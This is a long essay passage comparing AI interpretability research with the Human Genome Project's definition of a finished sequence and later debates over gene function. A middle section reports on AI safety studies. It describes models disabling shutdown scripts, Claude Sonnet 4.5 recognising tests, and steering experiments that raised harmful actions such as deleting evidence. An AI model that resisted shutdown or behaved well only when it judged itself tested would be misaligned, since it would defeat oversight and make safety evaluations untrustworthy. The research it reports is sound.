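A short explanation also would not necessarily make a smaller model possible. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, use factual recall to show why. They define a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, capital and Paris. Given the first two, the model has to supply the third. In the algorithm they consider, the model boosts the attributes that go with each part of the prompt, adds up the scores and picks the highest. For example, if "France" gives one point each to Paris, Lyon and cheese,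 and "capital" gives one point each to Paris, Rome and Tokyo, Paris wins with two points. Disabling the boost from "capital" would leave Paris tied with Lyon and cheese.

This explanation could cover thousands of facts, but the model would still need space to store them, just as someone who understands how a telephone directory works still needs the numbers in it. For some safety questions, the stored facts matter as much as the method of looking them up. For example, an inspector cannot tell from the lookup method alone whether a model contains instructions for making nerve gas.

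There is also some evidence that networks become simpler during training. In grokking, a model seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to perform well on new ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the model's internal complexity typically falls during this change, apparently because something more compact replaces the memorised examples. This partly answers Hendrycks and Hiscott, but a network can become simpler and still be far too complicated for a person to follow.

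Their more serious point is that a short explanation will tend to leave out unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. A large part of a model's complexity goes into handling these cases. An explanation that correctly predicted a model's behaviour in 99.9 percent of a million conversations would still fail in a thousand, and those might include the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott give examples of explanations that did not hold up. In 2021, researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding a group of neurons that seemed to handle one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but the neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns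 of activity across many neurons, which Hendrycks has worked on himself.

Vilas and colleagues are less pessimistic, and blame incomplete descriptions of mechanisms. Many interpretability researchers find a component that affects a behaviour and stop there, without working out what operation it performs. This is the same mistake as believing that a transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*. In one case, researchers identified layers that carried factual information in a GPT model, but this did not ensure that they could edit the facts there. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in speech, but they understood the separate parts much better once they had proposed the steps that processing speech requires. Vilas and colleagues recommend using ideas about the task to guide the search for mechanisms, and using the mechanisms to correct the ideas. They accept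 that an explanation with gaps can be useful in the meantime.

### How engineers read a chip

In the chip experiment, complete data and a particular set of methods were not enough to explain the chip, but a better set of methods might have been. Jonas and Kording describe the experiment as a test of the naive use of common methods. They recorded only the start of each game, and their version of dimensionality reduction could detect only linear relationships. They also chose not to write programs that would make the chip do one thing at a time, because neuroscientists cannot do that to a brain. Interpretability researchers can choose a network's inputs freely, so they have a way around this last limitation.

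Engineers reverse engineer chips by starting with ideas about the design. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. A full adder handles one column of a binary sum. It takes the column's two digits and the carry from the previous column, and produces a sum digit and a new carry. The three input bits have eight possible combinations, each with two output bits, so a complete test checks 16 bits. A circuit that gave random answers would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Someone with the wiring diagram and the idea of an adder could therefore confirm a good candidate quickly.

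So a complete map can lead to an explanation if people bring the right hypotheses to it. Engineers studying the 6502 already know what kinds of parts chip designers use, but nobody chose the internal parts of a trained network. The clock-arithmetic network is encouraging because researchers identified an algorithm that no programmer had put there. But the network was small, and mathematicians already knew about Fourier transforms. A large model may use methods that nobody has thought of.

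People may not need to read the whole explanation, because a computer could search an account millions of pages long and answer questions about it. This would avoid the limits of human memory, but the account would still have to offer more than the model does. The simulated 6502 was already a perfect machine-readable description of the chip, and it could predict the voltage on every wire without revealing what an adder was. A useful account of a language model would have to help us answer questions that we cannot settle by running the model, such as whether any input would make it deceive a user. Someone would also have to define deception in terms the computer could check. Engineers can verify a chip with software because they can specify precisely what the chip should do, but they have no comparable specification for honesty.

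## The case for partial maps aimed at particular questions

Pragmatic interpretability starts from questions such as whether a language model behaves differently during safety tests or why it ignored an instruction. A researcher can ask these questions even while doubting that anyone will ever fully explain the model.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) is the main statement of this position. The company's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, used to aim for complete reverse engineering. It now works on specific safety problems and wants more researchers to do the same.

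### Why the DeepMind team changed course

The team was disappointed that ambitious work, including its own, had achieved so little. Language models had also become harder to reverse engineer. Most techniques analyse a single pass through the network, which produces one token (a word or part of a word). Recent models often write long chains of reasoning and may call outside tools before they answer. Each token depends partly on chance and becomes part of the input for the next pass, so an explanation of one pass may cover very little of how the model reached its answer.

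Experiments on a network can mislead too. If researchers disable a component and the output stays the same, the component may have been irrelevant, or other components may have compensated for its loss, an effect called self-repair. Feature dictionaries still leave a reconstruction error that does not appear to be going away. Some researchers build models that are easier to interpret from the start, but the team sees no sign that this will become cheap enough for the most advanced models.

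Models have started to do things that safety researchers could once only speculate about, such as detecting when they are being tested and exploiting loopholes in their training tasks. The team also takes seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work, will arrive within two to five years. It therefore favours research that produces useful results soon, though it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away.

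None of this proves that complete decomposition is impossible. The team writes, "We can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment", and it sees reverse engineering as one bet among several. More contentiously, it demands that researchers judge this bet by results on practical tasks as well. Gao, who defends the ambitious goal, would rather test how well an explanation holds up inside the model.

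The team thinks that networks contain some legible structure and many messier rules of thumb, and it is willing to leave the rules of thumb unexplained. But those rules may govern the unusual cases that worried Hendrycks and Hiscott.

### Proxy tasks

The team calls its real goal a North Star. One example is stopping future models from acting differently when someone tests them. Nobody can work on this directly because those models don't exist yet, so researchers choose a proxy task, which is an objective task on today's models that tracks progress toward the goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had got closer to the North Star.

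In one such task, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it. The team admires an early version of this task but criticizes it for giving the investigators a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, because they could find much of the answer with a good search tool.

A proxy task can also test understanding by asking researchers to predict how changing part of a model will affect its behavior. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests.

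The team came to rely on proxy tasks after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. For months it measured progress mainly by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs reconstructed activations. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody could say how much a slightly smaller error helped. The team learned far more once it tried to use SAEs for particular tasks.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that confirms they have found something. It also recommends trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The team then stated in the prompt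 that shutdown came first, and the model always complied, so there was no need to look inside the network. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 example

The DeepMind team's motivating example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic gave the model 100 made-up scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence against itself while nobody was logging its actions. It took no harmful action in any of them, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had done so in about 11 percent. But in over 80 percent of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that the situation looked like a test, so researchers couldn't tell whether it would behave as well outside one.

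They tried to suppress this awareness by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations while it runs. One way to find a direction is to compare two prompts, such as one that describes the assistant as undergoing a test and one that describes it as having a conversation with a user. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations of (3, 1) at the end of the first prompt and (1, 1) at the end of the second. The difference is (2, 0). If the activations in a later scenario are (4, 5), subtracting the difference leaves (2, 5). In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers subtracted a scaled version of a much longer list of numbers at every token.

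Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) gives results for 14 directions, ten from an SAE and four from pairs of prompts. Subtracting any of them made the model mention tests less often. For most of them, the rate of harmful actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5 percent. The highest rate was 8 to 9 percent, which is the source of DeepMind's figure of roughly 8 percent. The researchers also subtracted ten randomly chosen SAE features and saw no harmful actions, which makes it less likely that the increases came simply from damaging the model.

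Anthropic's results don't support a claim as strong as DeepMind's conclusion that the original tests "weren't measuring alignment; they were measuring evaluation awareness". In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test every time, but steering raised its harmful actions only from zero to one or a few. Sonnet 4's rate of harmful actions was over 40 percent. In scenarios about financial crime, steering produced no harmful actions. Anthropic took these results as signs that much of the improvement was genuine.

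The 8 percent figure is also rough. It is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the strength of the steering to produce large visible effects. With 8 cases in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent. Anthropic also could not rule out that the directions carried some information about good behaviour as well as about tests, in which case subtracting them might have directly made the model less ethical.

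Even so, the experiment gave Anthropic a good reason to distrust a perfect score. The researchers knew roughly what to intervene on, but Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism.

In the conference talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda contrasts the success of this simple subtraction with the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding, which he dismisses as useless here. That is too harsh, because an SAE's incomplete dictionary of features had been useful. Anthropic had used an SAE to compare an earlier version of the model with the final one, and found that features for fake or fictional content had become more active on the tests. In a separate set of longer tests, subtracting the feature for fake or suspicious content was among the interventions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour.

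In a companion post, Google DeepMind describes interpretability as good for finding qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision, and therefore prefers "narrow incrimination" to "universal exoneration". If a model inserts a security flaw into important code, for example, researchers might gather evidence about whether it was scheming or just confused. They can do this without inspecting every feature, but they give up the general assurance that enumerative safety was meant to provide.

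### Objections

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on the DeepMind post, argues that choosing projects by their expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had come up with them. Ngo imagines them also limiting themselves to plans they expected to work within ten years.

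Rohin Shah, also at DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world is incremental. He expects many modest improvements to reduce the risk from AI substantially, even if none of them solves the whole problem. Ngo clarified that he doesn't think human survival depends on understanding intelligence from first principles. But he wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it worked, would let people know in advance that they had solved the problem. Shah accepts that his preferred methods might prevent a catastrophe without anyone knowing beforehand that they would.

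The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to pursue it, but thinks too many already prefer that kind of work. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answers the DeepMind post with the story of Galileo's telescope. Around 1600, artisans on the Venetian island of Murano made spectacle lenses. Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and showed Venetian senators ships too far away to see with the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. When a reader objected that Galileo had been hoping to inform the great debates of his time, Bau agreed and revised the passage.

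The revised story supports research driven by curiosity but offers little reason to make complete maps. Galileo investigated a particular question with a tool that came out of practical work, and he didn't need a catalogue of the stars first. According to DeepMind, the Sonnet experiment also began with curiosity, when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a discovery but not particularly helpful for making one.

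In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh worries that researchers will improve their scores without learning anything. Pragmatic researchers compare the results of studying a model's internals with those of easier methods that ignore the internals. They may abandon a project that reveals something about the model but does worse in this comparison. Eventually, a better score could become the only kind of progress anyone recognises.

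Yogesh's example is natural language autoencoders, a method Anthropic published in May 2026 that trains a model to translate activations into readable text. Anthropic warns that the text may describe things that are not in the activations, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the explanation. A safety team that relied on this text might be monitoring reasoning that never occurred in the model.

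DeepMind answers that proxy tasks can test understanding directly, as the hidden-goal game does. This works if researchers choose such tasks, but the method does not require them to. DeepMind describes the main result of the Sonnet experiment as an application and "not about understanding". Putting application ahead of understanding is reasonable for a team whose purpose is to make AI safer, but it would be a mistake if the same intervention failed on the next model and nobody knew why.

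Optimising for a proxy can also make it a worse measure of the goal, a problem called Goodhart's law. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the DeepMind post, describes this as the main risk. DeepMind's example is a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception. DeepMind advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxies could fail, but they can't compare a proxy with the behaviour of models that nobody has built.

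*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise in which an AI assistant studies the model. In one design, an encoder compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder predicts the model's behaviour from that list alone. Better knowledge of the model should improve the predictions, so in principle training pushes the assistant toward a complete understanding. People would ask it only the questions they care about. They would be relying on a second system they don't fully understand, so they would need to check its answers by experiment.

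### Work since the change of course

In 2026 the DeepMind researchers, now writing as the Language Model Interpretability team, published a series of informal updates on practical problems. Joshua Engels and colleagues traced many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, the training stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses. This finding suggested filtering the examples, which doesn't require a map of the network.

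In 2025 Anthropic recommended making audits of a model's internals a standard part of safety testing before release. Its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 shows that the problem of Sonnet 4.5 recognising tests has not gone away in the newer model. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have been modest so far.

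### Where the three views disagree

People who want complete maps, people who doubt that such maps explain anything, and people who would settle for partial ones disagree on six main questions:

- Can anyone recognise a complete map? The genome project had an error rate to aim for, and interpretability researchers have no counterpart yet.
- Does a full parts list reveal what the parts do? Supporters of mapping expect it to make functions much easier to find, while Lazebnik's radio story suggests that it may not.
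- Does wiring determine behaviour? If it does, a sufficiently accurate connectome should predict what an animal's neurons will do. If chemical signals or the state of the animal matter as much, it won't.
- Does a working simulation explain the system? The simulated 6502 did not, but supporters of simulation reply that it lets researchers try experiments they could never perform on the original.
- Is prediction a good enough payoff? A pragmatist may be satisfied with a method that reliably predicts or prevents harmful behaviour. Someone who wants an explanation will ask whether the method would still work under conditions that nobody has tested.
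- Are networks easier to map than organisms? Interpretability researchers have far better access to their subject, but evolution may have left biologists with more recognisable parts.

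## Why the genome project could tell when it was finished

A DNA sequence is easier to finish than most catalogues because biologists knew in advance what an entry looks like. Each entry is one of four letters, which they had known for decades before the Human Genome Project began. The letters in each chromosome form a single line, so a missing stretch has a definite place, either between two known stretches or at an end. Biologists also knew that the whole genome was about 3 billion letters long, so they could estimate what fraction of it they had read.

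Genome researchers could also check their work by comparing repeated readings of the same stretch of DNA, without knowing what it does. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, called reads, and make some mistakes. Suppose a machine gets one letter in 100 wrong, independently in each read, and is equally likely to report any of the three wrong letters. The chance that two reads contain the same error at a given position is 0.01 × 0.01 × ⅓, or about 1 in 30,000. For three reads, it is 1 in 9 million.

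Agreement between reads is much weaker evidence if they all contain the same mistakes. If some feature of the DNA causes the machine to make the same error every time, a hundred reads will agree on the wrong letter. In *Standard Finishing Practices and Annotation of Problem Regions* (2001), NHGRI therefore asked sequencing centres to read each region on both strands or with a second chemical method, unless the data were already of high quality.

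### How much random reading misses

Suppose each read covers 500 letters and starts at a random point in a genome of 3 billion. Each read then has a 1 in 6 million chance of covering a given letter. After 6 million reads, the machine has read 3 billion letters, an average of once per letter, but it will have read some letters several times and others not at all. The chance that every read misses a given letter is (1 − 1/6,000,000)^6,000,000, or about 0.37.

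The average coverage, c, is the total number of letters read divided by the length of the genome. The share of letters missed is about e^(−c), where e is roughly 2.718. *Physical Mapping Calculator*, an online planning tool, uses the equivalent formula 1 − e^(−c) for the share covered.

| Average coverage | Share missed | Letters missed out of 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 36.8% | 1.1 billion |
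| 4x | 1.8% | 55 million |
| 8x | 0.034% | 1 million |

The million letters missing at 8x would be spread across about 16,000 gaps, averaging some 60 letters each. A gap follows a read if no other read runs past its end, which also has a probability of e^(−c), and there are 48 million reads. Every extra unit of coverage divides the number of missing letters by 2.7, and at 22x the expected number falls below one. If the formula accounted for everything, more sequencing would be enough to finish a genome.

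A fixed unit also let the planners set a target price. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*, they aimed to finish sequence for less than 25 cents a letter, and by November 2002 the cost was under 9 cents. At 9 cents, 3 billion letters would cost $270 million, a tenth of what the whole project spent. That total also paid for new technology, the genomes of other organisms, and years of sequencing at higher prices.

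### Why repeats break the formula

The formula assumes that every part of the genome is equally likely to turn up in a read. It also counts a letter as found once a machine has read it, even if nobody can tell where the read belongs. Placing reads is a serious problem because about 54 percent of the human genome is repetitive, according to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*.

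Cutting either GCACAT or GCACACAT into every possible three-letter read gives the same four distinct reads: GCA, CAC, ACA and CAT. These reads cover every letter, but they don't show whether "CA" occurs twice or three times. More three-letter reads won't determine the number, although counting how often each one turns up would give some evidence. A single read long enough to span the whole repeat would show how many times "CA" occurs.

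Real repeats can be far longer. One repeated unit, which encodes part of the cell's protein-making machinery, is about 45,000 letters long. Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022) report in *The complete sequence of a human genome* that a person has 315 nearly identical copies on average, though the number varies widely. A 500-letter read from the middle of one copy could belong to almost any of them.

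The project's reads weren't a random sample either. Its researchers first copied long pieces of human DNA inside bacteria, then worked out where each piece belonged on a chromosome. Nurk and colleagues explain that this method captured too little of the repetitive DNA. The pieces also came from several donors, and at some gaps the DNA on the two sides came from donors whose chromosomes differed in structure, so no sequence could join the two sides.

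As a result, when researchers finally read 182 million letters that were absent from the standard reference, 92.4 percent were repeats. The reference had been missing particular kinds of DNA almost entirely, whereas random gaps would have left every kind slightly incomplete.

### The rule for "finished"

In 1988, the scientists who recommended the project weren't sure that even 99.9 percent accuracy was possible, as one of them recalled in NHGRI's announcement of the project's completion. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1997, the sequencing centres agreed on a higher standard of at most one error in 10,000 letters for most of the sequence. Two people's DNA differs at roughly one letter in 1,000, so at that standard real differences between people would greatly outnumber the errors.

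According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, the agreement also made each centre responsible for closing the gaps it left. If a centre couldn't close a gap, it had to state the gap's size, how it had measured it, and why the gap remained. The centres also endorsed a trial in which they would exchange raw data, reassemble it, and look for discrepancies with the sequence in the public database. Two centres would receive the same data, in the hope that they would compete to find errors.

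Outsiders could also look for errors, because the data were public. In 1991, US policy allowed researchers six months to release their results. At the first Bermuda meeting, in 1996, participants agreed that centres should release assembled sequence as soon as possible, and some centres would do so automatically every day. In April 1997, NHGRI required its large-scale sequencing grantees to release any assembly of 2,000 letters or more within 24 hours.

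The 2001 rules also covered repeats that a centre couldn't resolve. The centre had to connect the repeat to unique DNA on both sides, try to measure its length, and add the label "unresolved tandem repeat". The length estimate might still be wrong, but users would know from the label not to rely on it.

The working draft of June 2000 covered 90 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome and had about 150,000 gaps. By April 2003, the project had covered 99 percent of that part, against a target of 95 percent, and fewer than 400 gaps remained. In 1990 Congress expected the work to cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and to end in 2005. It cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars and ended two and a half years early.

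The version that the consortium published in 2004 had 341 gaps. *Finishing the finished human chromosome 22 sequence* (Cole, McCann and colleagues, 2008) reports that 308 of them, with about 28 million letters missing, were in the euchromatin, the loosely packed DNA that contains most genes. The other 33 were in the heterochromatin, which is tightly packed and highly repetitive. The consortium's own checks found about one error in 100,000 letters, a tenth of the rate the standard allowed.

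### The last 8 percent

Closing the remaining gaps was slow. By 2008, Cole and colleagues had closed 8 of the 11 gaps in chromosome 22, one of the smallest chromosomes, and added about a million letters. Nobody had read a human chromosome from one end cap, or telomere, to the other until 2020, when *Telomere-to-telomere assembly of a complete human X chromosome* reported closing the last 29 gaps in the X chromosome.

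Two years later, Nurk and colleagues, working as the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, published a sequence of 3.055 billion letters, including the 8 percent of the genome missing from the reference. They used two kinds of machine. One produced reads of about 20,000 letters with an error rate of 0.1 percent, accurate enough to distinguish repeats that differed slightly. The other made many more errors, but its reads were over 100,000 letters long and could span repeats that the first could not resolve.

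The consortium also chose an easier genome. Most human cells have one set of chromosomes from each parent, so two slightly different stretches of DNA may be two copies of a repeat or the mother's and father's versions of the same stretch. The consortium avoided this ambiguity by using cells from a hydatidiform mole, an abnormal pregnancy. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* describes these cells as having two nearly identical copies of the father's DNA. The cells have no Y chromosome, so the 2022 sequence doesn't include one.

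The researchers put the reads in order by building a graph in which each node was a stretch of sequence and each link was an overlap. A chromosome was a path through the graph. If a stretch occurred three times in the chromosome, the path had to cross its node three times, and the stretch would produce about three times as many reads as one that occurred once. Where several paths were still possible, the longest reads usually showed which was right.

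The new sequence had an estimated one error per 10 million letters, or about 300 in all. The 2003 standard would have allowed about 300,000. Other researchers had already sequenced 647 long pieces of DNA from the same cells, and the new sequence matched 644 of them almost perfectly. In the other three cases, the errors were in the older sequences.

The genome that Nurk and colleagues call "truly complete" still has some uncertain parts. On three chromosomes, even the longest reads couldn't show the order of the 45,000-letter repeats. The researchers grouped similar copies, in numbers that matched their estimates, and warned users to treat these regions as models. Possible problems affect 0.3 percent of the sequence, compared with 8 percent of the old reference.

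A complete sequence from one cell line also omits most of the variation between people, so researchers have begun to build a pangenome, a reference that combines many people's genomes. *Genetics of inherited peripheral neuropathies and the next frontier* mentions a plan to sequence 350 people and their parents by the end of 2024. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* reports that by 2026 researchers had sequenced 65 people from diverse backgrounds and assembled each person's two sets of chromosomes separately. They read 39 percent of the chromosomes from end to end. The project can meet a target of 350 people, but it can't finish recording human variation, because every newborn has some new mutations.

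### Was "finished" a redefinition?

Eric Lander, who had led the laboratory that sequenced more of the genome for the public project than any other, told a reporter, "I always say 'finished' is a term of art" (Begley, 2017, *Psst, the human genome was never completely sequenced*). Craig Venter, who had led a rival private effort, said more bluntly that the genome "was never fully sequenced" (Scientific American, *The Human Genome Was Never Completely Sequenced*).

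The written standard became looser. The 1997 agreement set "no gaps" as a long-term goal, and the 2001 rules repeated the phrase. Between the two, NHGRI published a plan that promised to finish "the complete human genome sequence" by the end of 2003. In 2003, its definition of a finished sequence allowed any gap that existing technology could not reliably close. But the project had already been working this way for years. The chromosome 22 sequence that met the standard in 1999 had 11 gaps, so the project's leaders did not invent the exception at the last moment to meet a deadline.

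The exception is still a weakness, because any project can satisfy a rule that excuses whatever its methods can't do. The genome project limited this weakness by making its other requirements numerical and having researchers report the gaps they left. A reader in 2003 could find out how much was missing and roughly where.

The percentage also depended on what the project counted. The same sequence covered 99 percent of the gene-containing regions but only about 92 percent of the whole genome. NHGRI thought the remaining gaps contained very few genes, and it was largely right about protein-coding genes. The 2022 sequence added nearly 200 million letters but only 99 predicted protein-coding genes, about half a percent of all such genes. But the missing regions also included the centromeres, which cells need to divide properly. Around the time of the announcement, *An Assessment of the Sequence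 Gaps* (Eichler, Clark and She) described scientists as still debating whether sequencing all the heterochromatin was worth the cost.

Waiting for a sequence with no gaps would have kept the project open for about 19 more years. Scientists would still have had the data, since the centres released it as they produced it. But a large sequencing operation was poorly suited to closing the remaining gaps, which required new machines. Stopping also had a drawback. Nurk and colleagues report limited progress on the gaps in the following years, and the reference still had 151 million unknown letters when their team replaced them.

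Stopping in 2003 was a sound engineering choice, but the publicity obscured this. Scientific American's *Completing the Human Genome Sequence (Again)*, which defends the project's leaders, points out that they had written "essentially complete" and blames the bolder claims on champagne. NHGRI correctly announced in its headline that the consortium had completed the Human Genome Project, but the New York Times wrongly reported that the human genome itself was complete.

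### What a completion criterion requires

To know when a catalogue is finished, people have to agree on what counts as an entry and be able to recognise one without already knowing what it does. They also need to know the total number of entries, or have a boundary that marks the end, such as the two ends of a chromosome. They need separate measurements that could disagree, or they can't estimate the error rate. The catalogue has to describe a particular object, such as one person's genome, because a species keeps changing. Its makers also have to report where their method fails, because the average result can be excellent even when one kind of entry is almost entirely missing.

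A connectome meets most of these conditions. Researchers can count the neurons, the map ends where the tissue ends, and two people can trace the same images and compare their results. Synapses are harder to identify, because someone has to judge from an image whether two cells form a junction or merely touch. A finished connectome also describes only one animal, and another may be wired a little differently.

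It is much harder to tell when a feature dictionary is complete, because researchers have neither a settled definition of a feature nor a known total. They choose the size of the dictionary before they train the SAE, so filling it doesn't show that they have found everything. Reconstruction error measures how much of the activation the SAE fails to reproduce, not how many features it has missed. An SAE could omit a feature that is active in one input in a million with almost no increase in its average error. Researchers can train a second SAE as a check, but if the two divide the same activations into different features, there is no fixed set of units, like DNA's four bases, to show which one is wrong.

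## What the human genome sequence explained and what it left unexplained

The Human Genome Project's goal, as Dahl (2004) describes it in *Genomics*, was simply to sequence the genome, without distinguishing the parts that code for proteins from the rest. In 2003 NHGRI launched a second project, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), to find out what the parts do. President Bill Clinton had promised the public much more when he announced the working draft in June 2000, saying it would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Ten years later Francis Collins, who had led the public project, conceded that it had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

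The sequence has been most valuable as a tool. Chen and Flint noted that a single laboratory can now easily find a mutation that causes a disease. Cancer researchers can find the mutations a tumour has acquired by comparing its DNA with that of the patient's healthy cells, and can sometimes choose a drug accordingly. Sequencing has also become routine. The original project took 13 years to produce one reference sequence, while *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (UK Biobank Whole-Genome Sequencing Consortium, 2025) reported on nearly half a million people. Most such sequencing still needs the reference, because the machines read DNA in short fragments and software places each fragment by matching it to the reference.

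The project succeeded at mapping the genome, and the map made very good tools possible, but the project's record on explanation is more mixed. Biologists can often explain a disease caused by one damaged gene by tracing the damage to a protein and then to the symptoms. They have had much more trouble explaining traits that depend on thousands of genetic differences, and even determining which parts of the genome do anything.

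### Genes without known functions

Before the human genome was sequenced, many biologists expected it to contain about 100,000 protein-coding genes. The real number is about 20,000. Budowle (2013), in *ENCODE and its first impractical application*, calls the count "paltry" and wonders how so few genes could be enough for such a complex organism. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* reports that some population geneticists had come much closer, with estimates around 30,000 and an upper limit of 40,000. Their estimates were lower because each extra gene is another target for harmful mutations, which limits how many a species can have.

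The count also depends on whether one counts genes or their protein-coding versions, since cells can join the pieces of a gene in different combinations. The catalogue that ENCODE used in 2012 had an average of about four such versions per gene, or some 80,000 in all, but neither total shows what the proteins do.

The functions of many human genes are still unknown. Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023), in *Functional unknomics*, built a database called the Unknome, which ranks proteins by how little is known about them. They then picked 260 obscure genes that humans share with fruit flies. A gene that has survived in both lineages for hundreds of millions of years probably does something useful. When they reduced the activity of each gene in flies, some of the flies died. Tests on the rest turned up genes that affect fertility, development, movement, resistance to stress and the way cells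 deal with faulty proteins. According to *A machine learning classifier to identify and prioritise genes*, a later paper that builds on this work, most of the poorly understood genes tested turned out to have a function.

This is good evidence for completing a parts list. Biologists tend to study proteins that are already well studied, and without the full list nobody could have picked out the neglected ones. But the list had been available for two decades, and learning what the neglected genes do still took experiments. The results are also only a start. If a fly moves badly without a certain gene, the gene is necessary for normal movement, which is about as much as Lazebnik's biologists learned by pulling parts out of radios. Rocha and colleagues got further with one gene, which they confirmed as a component of Notch signalling, a system that cells use to influence how their neighbours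 develop. Biologists already understand a good deal about Notch, so they can relate the new component to a known mechanism. Genes of unknown function are even more common in microbes, where *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* puts their share at 40 to 60 percent.

### The dispute over "functional" DNA

Genes that code for proteins take up only about 2 percent of the genome. In 2012 the ENCODE researchers announced that they had assigned functions to 80 percent of the genome. Evolutionary studies had put the functional share much lower, between 3 and 15 percent, according to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*.

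Researchers using the evolutionary method look for DNA that has changed less than it would have if mutations there were harmless. Suppose two species separated long enough ago that 30 percent of their DNA letters differ wherever mutations do no harm. A stretch of 1,000 letters should then contain about 300 differences. If it contains only 50, natural selection has probably removed most of the other mutations because they damaged something the animal needed.

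ENCODE looked for biochemical activity instead. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if, for example, a protein attached to it or a cell copied it into RNA, in at least one of the cell types tested. Copying into RNA alone accounted for 62 percent of the genome. But cells also copy DNA into RNA by accident, as *Genomic indicators of gene function* points out, so activity by itself is weak evidence that the DNA is useful.

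In *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013) attacked the 80 percent figure on these grounds. They estimated that selection preserves less than 10 percent of the genome. If 80 percent were functional, at least 70 percent of the genome would have to do a job yet never suffer a harmful mutation, which they considered absurd.

The two sides used different meanings of "function". *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* distinguishes what a piece of DNA does from why it exists, and illustrates the difference with a car that hits a pedestrian. The hood injures the pedestrian and the pedestrian dents the hood, but neither exists for that purpose.

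In *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, Mattick and Dinger (2013) defended ENCODE. To decide whether DNA has changed unusually slowly, researchers compare it with DNA they take to be useless, often the remains of transposons, sequences that copy themselves around the genome. Mattick and Dinger object that treating these remains as useless assumes part of what the researchers want to prove, and that DNA which regulates genes can change a lot and keep working. The charge of circularity is fair, but researchers can also compare DNA with letters inside genes that can change without altering the protein. Much of the genome evolves as freely as those letters do.

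Graur and colleagues had the stronger argument about the headline figure. ENCODE's own strictest count, limited to short sites where regulatory proteins appear to attach, covered only 8.5 percent of the genome, so much of the disagreement came from how function was defined. ENCODE later tightened its definition. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* requires biochemical activities to have "mechanistic roles" in regulation, and *Perspectives on ENCODE* describes nearly a million regulatory elements as candidates. The evolutionary definition can also miss DNA that matters to medicine, because selection does little to remove variants that cause illness only in old age.

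Interpretability researchers could end up in the same argument. An SAE feature may activate reliably on legal documents without the network using it for anything. At least researchers can remove the feature and see within minutes whether the output changes, though they would have to allow for self-repair, in which other parts of the network compensate for the removal.

### The missing heritability of height

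Height is easy to measure and runs strongly in families, so geneticists have studied it more thoroughly than almost any other trait. They start from its heritability, the share of the variation in height within a population that comes from genetic differences. Because heritability describes a population, a figure of 80 percent doesn't mean that genes account for 80 percent of any one person's height.

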